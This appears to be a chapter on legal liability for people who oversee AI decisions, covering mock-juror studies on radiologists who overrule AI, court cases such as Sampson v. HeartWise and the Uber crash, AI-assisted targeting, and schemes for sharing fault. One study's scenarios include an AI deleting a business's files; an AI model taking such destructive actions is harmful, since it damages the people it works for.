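In 2020, following the AI's advice raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points whichever dose they gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.68. A doctor who gave the unusual dose on the AI's advice was therefore rated higher than one who gave the standard dose against it. By 2023, following the advice raised ratings by only 0.42 points among American participants, who no longer rated those two doctors significantly differently. Attitudes may have changed, but the question was also worded slightly differently.

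The doctor in these experiments always had an AI, so the experiments can't show whether using one increases the risk of liability. Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, led a randomised study of more than 1,300 people that addresses this question. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that participants considered radiologists more culpable for missing an abnormality if the AI had found it. Bernstein warns that a radiologist in this position could be worse off than one who missed the abnormality without using AI.

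Telling the mock jurors how often the AI made mistakes reduced the liability they perceived, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. This makes sense if the AI often raises false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 brain scans show bleeding, and an AI flags 45 of them along with 105 healthy scans. Seventy per cent of its flags are false, so a radiologist who rejects one is usually right, but a juror who hears only that the AI found the bleed can't know this.

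Bernstein's group then tested whether the order of work matters, in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. The 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed bleeding on a brain scan that an AI had correctly flagged. The patient received a drug that is dangerous when the brain is bleeding and suffered irreversible damage. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's finding, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient. That fell to 52.9% when the radiologist had read the scan first without the AI and then again with it.

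The radiologist made the same mistake and rejected the same correct warning in both versions. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may reward the more deliberate process of reading twice and see a single reading as deference to the AI. Deference fits poorly as an explanation, because the radiologist had overruled the AI. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether reading twice would reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality. Reading twice may also protect doctors more than patients, since judging first did not make doctors more accurate in the heart-sound trial.

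Mock jurors' judgments may differ from court outcomes. The participants in these experiments read short written cases, whereas real jurors hear evidence and opposing experts, and many claims settle before trial. Jurors' likely reactions still matter because they influence what the parties will accept in a settlement. In each experiment the AI gave a flag or a recommendation, so the results don't show how jurors would treat a doctor who overrode a 98% confidence score or left a file unread.

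Every case also began with an injury, since nobody sues over an override that saved a patient. A doctor who wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has a reason to follow the system even when their own judgment is better.

### What courts have decided

Few decided cases bear directly on overseers. One of the closest is from Alabama, where a 29-year-old man went to a clinic for a heart check in 2015 because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic sent his test data to a company whose software labelled each result "normal" or "abnormal". His heart ultrasound came back as normal, and a nurse practitioner told him, in effect, that he was healthy. He died 17 days later of an inherited heart condition.

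The state's Supreme Court ruled on his widow's claims in 2023, in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (available on FindLaw). It rejected the negligence claim against the software company because interpreting the results was the clinic's job and the widow's experts had not said that the program was negligently designed. One expert blamed the clinic for using a screening program meant for people in their fifties on such a young man. The court revived the negligence claims against the two doctors, but only because the doctors had never asked the lower court to dismiss those claims. It did not decide whether a reasonable doctor would have looked beyond the word "normal".

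Mello and Guha report that in another American case, Lowe v. Cerner, the court upheld a claim that a hospital program's defective interface led doctors to believe they had scheduled medication when they had not. Such claims are difficult because patients usually have to identify a specific design fault, not just show that the software made an error. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* (2026), written by a law firm, finds that no clear framework has emerged for claims against AI developers.

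AFP reports that Spain's National Court ordered the interior ministry to pay €180,000 to the family of a woman whose husband murdered her in 2016. Police had rejected her request for protection a month earlier because he had no criminal record and they concluded that she faced little risk. Magro Servet (2021), in *La responsabilidad patrimonial del Estado por defectuoso control de la valoración*, treats the judgment as a case of state liability for defective control of a risk assessment. Spanish police make such assessments with VioGén and usually follow its recommendations. State liability lets a family recover money without making one officer pay for the failings of the whole procedure.

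### Criminal liability for relying on a probability

Criminal liability usually requires more than carelessness. The war crime of attacking civilians requires direct intent, according to *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025; "AWS" means autonomous weapons systems). A commander who approves a strike because a system rates a man as 90% likely to be a militant does not intend to kill a civilian, even if the system is wrong.

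It is less clear what the commander knows. If each of 100 approved targets has an independent 10% chance of being a mistake, the commander should expect about ten mistakes, and the chance of none is less than 1 in 30,000. The commander therefore knows that the system has almost certainly misidentified someone, but not whom. A prosecutor could argue that the commander knowingly accepted civilian deaths, while the defence could argue that each decision was probably right.

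Bo expects cases about AI-supported targeting to depend less on intent and more on knowledge and risk, with courts asking whether the user could foresee and understand the danger to civilians. Since people increasingly supervise these systems, prosecutors may also accuse them of failing to supervise or intervene. Bo knew of no prosecutions for war crimes committed with such systems.

Under this approach, a commander's liability would depend partly on what the display showed. A commander who saw "90%" could hardly claim to have thought the identification was certain. A recent image of children entering the building would be even stronger evidence that the commander knew of the risk, because it relates to that particular strike. But if courts punish commanders only for risks they knew about, armies have a reason to keep scores and images off the screen.

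An accuracy rate is also weak evidence of what a commander should have foreseen. Bo points out that a rate measured on test data may not hold in a new conflict, and that states have not agreed on how many errors are acceptable.

Bo replies to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who argues that soldiers' honest mistakes already go unpunished, and that autonomous weapons are a problem only if they widen this accountability gap. Heller expects the weapons to misidentify fewer targets than soldiers do. Bo answers that the existing gap is not inevitable and that human and machine errors are hard to separate. If an officer has 20 seconds to check a target, as the accounts of Lavender describe, a wrong approval may be what Bo calls a forced error, an error that earlier failures in the system made inevitable. Bo worries that courts will blame the operator or commander even though programmers and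 others also had some control.

### Does clear responsibility require a scapegoat?

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that the law should avoid making the overseer a scapegoat. They model an automated system as a program that can consult a human, and they classify systems by how many of the human's answers can change the result:

- In trivial monitoring, the human can only let the program finish or stop it. A route planner might offer a driver one route to accept or refuse.
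- In endpoint action, the human gives one answer at the end, and that answer is the result. The driver might choose from several routes.
- In involved interaction, the program consults the human repeatedly and uses the answers in its next steps. The driver and the planner would work out the route together.

Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction because each question the program asks gives the human some insight into what it is doing. But the more human answers feed into the result, the harder it is to establish which answer or calculation caused a mistake. They call this an unavoidable trade-off between explainability and responsibility.

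Calling the trade-off "unavoidable" seems too strong, because the mathematics defines the three arrangements but the argument for the trade-off is informal. If a program logs every question and answer, investigators can sometimes rerun it with one answer changed and see whether the result changes, although this is less informative if the human would then have answered later questions differently. The trade-off also concerns how often a person intervenes, not how much they see. A benefits official who reads the payroll record still makes one decision at the end, and the record makes it easier to work out what went wrong.

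Responsibility can also be clear but unfair. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, a case that Chiodo and colleagues class as trivial monitoring. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before. The driver, who had allegedly been watching a phone, faced criminal liability, while Uber did not. The driver was easy to identify as the last person who could have braked, which is how an operator becomes a moral crumple zone. But Uber had designed the warning and had far more time to improve it than the driver had to react to it.

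### Sharing liability

An AI system can't pay compensation, so its share of the blame has to go to a person or company. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on where that share goes. In it, 199 Americans read about accidents, such as an AI deleting a business's files, and divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case.

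The researchers then told participants that an AI can't legally be at fault. In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, some of its share moved to the victim or the user instead of the company. Often participants just scaled up everyone else's share in proportion, but in 26 judgments the victim or user gained more than scaling would explain. One participant first gave the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. Without the AI, the victim's share rose to 25% and the user's to 45%, while the company's fell to 30%. An overseer could be blamed in the same way, though these users were not official overseers.

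Different liability rules would give overseers, employers and makers different reasons to show or record information. The effects in the table are inferences from who would pay, not measured results.

| Rule | Who pays | Likely effect on displays and logs |
|---|---|---|
| Personal fault | The careless overseer | Overseers avoid overrides, and managers add files to the screen to protect themselves |
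| Employer liability | The employer, for its staff's mistakes | Employers provide evidence that staff have time to use |
| Strict product liability | The maker, without proof of negligence | Makers test their systems more and keep records of how they performed |
| Relative fault | Each party according to its share | Each party keeps records of the others' mistakes |
| Joint and several liability | Any party at fault can have to pay the full compensation | Wealthy companies check their partners' systems and records |

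Employers can already be held liable for the mistakes of human staff. Nguyen and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania case, Spencer v. Johnson, in which a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares to get 64%, which exceeded the state's 60% threshold for making one defendant liable for all the damages. They discuss treating an AI like an employee, so that the company deploying it would also bear the AI's share. A benefits agency would then gain nothing by attributing a mistake to the system instead of the official.

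Strict liability will apply to AI products released in the EU from 9 December 2026. This gives makers a strong reason to prevent errors, but they may also give overseers too many warnings so that they can blame someone for ignoring one. In some discrimination cases, a 2026 Colorado law divides liability between the developer and the organisation using the system according to their relative fault.

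Under relative fault, each party pays only its share of the damages, which can leave victims undercompensated. If a patient loses $100,000 and a wealthy maker is 10% at fault while a bankrupt clinic is 90% at fault, the patient would receive only $10,000. Under joint and several liability, the patient could recover the full amount from the maker. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this rule for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. It would protect victims from the effects of misplaced blame, but an overseer found slightly at fault could also have to pay the full amount unless the employer covered it.

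Chiodo and colleagues look instead to British cases about workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after working for several employers. Nobody could tell which employer's asbestos had caused the disease, so in 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it had caused. Courts could divide liability for an automated decision by how much each party had added to the risk. That would be harder to measure than years of exposure to asbestos, and would require records of the display, the workload and the system's earlier errors as well as the overseer's final decision.

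Companies can also divide liability by contract. Mello and Guha suggest that makers should pay for errors in a model's output and hospitals should pay for misuse. They also advise hospitals to demand information about how the maker tested the model and how to audit it. Many hospitals can do this because AI developers are competing for their business. But a maker can also use a contract to protect itself. The licence in the Alabama case left final decisions to the doctors, and Mello and Guha count this among the reasons the negligence claim against the software company failed.
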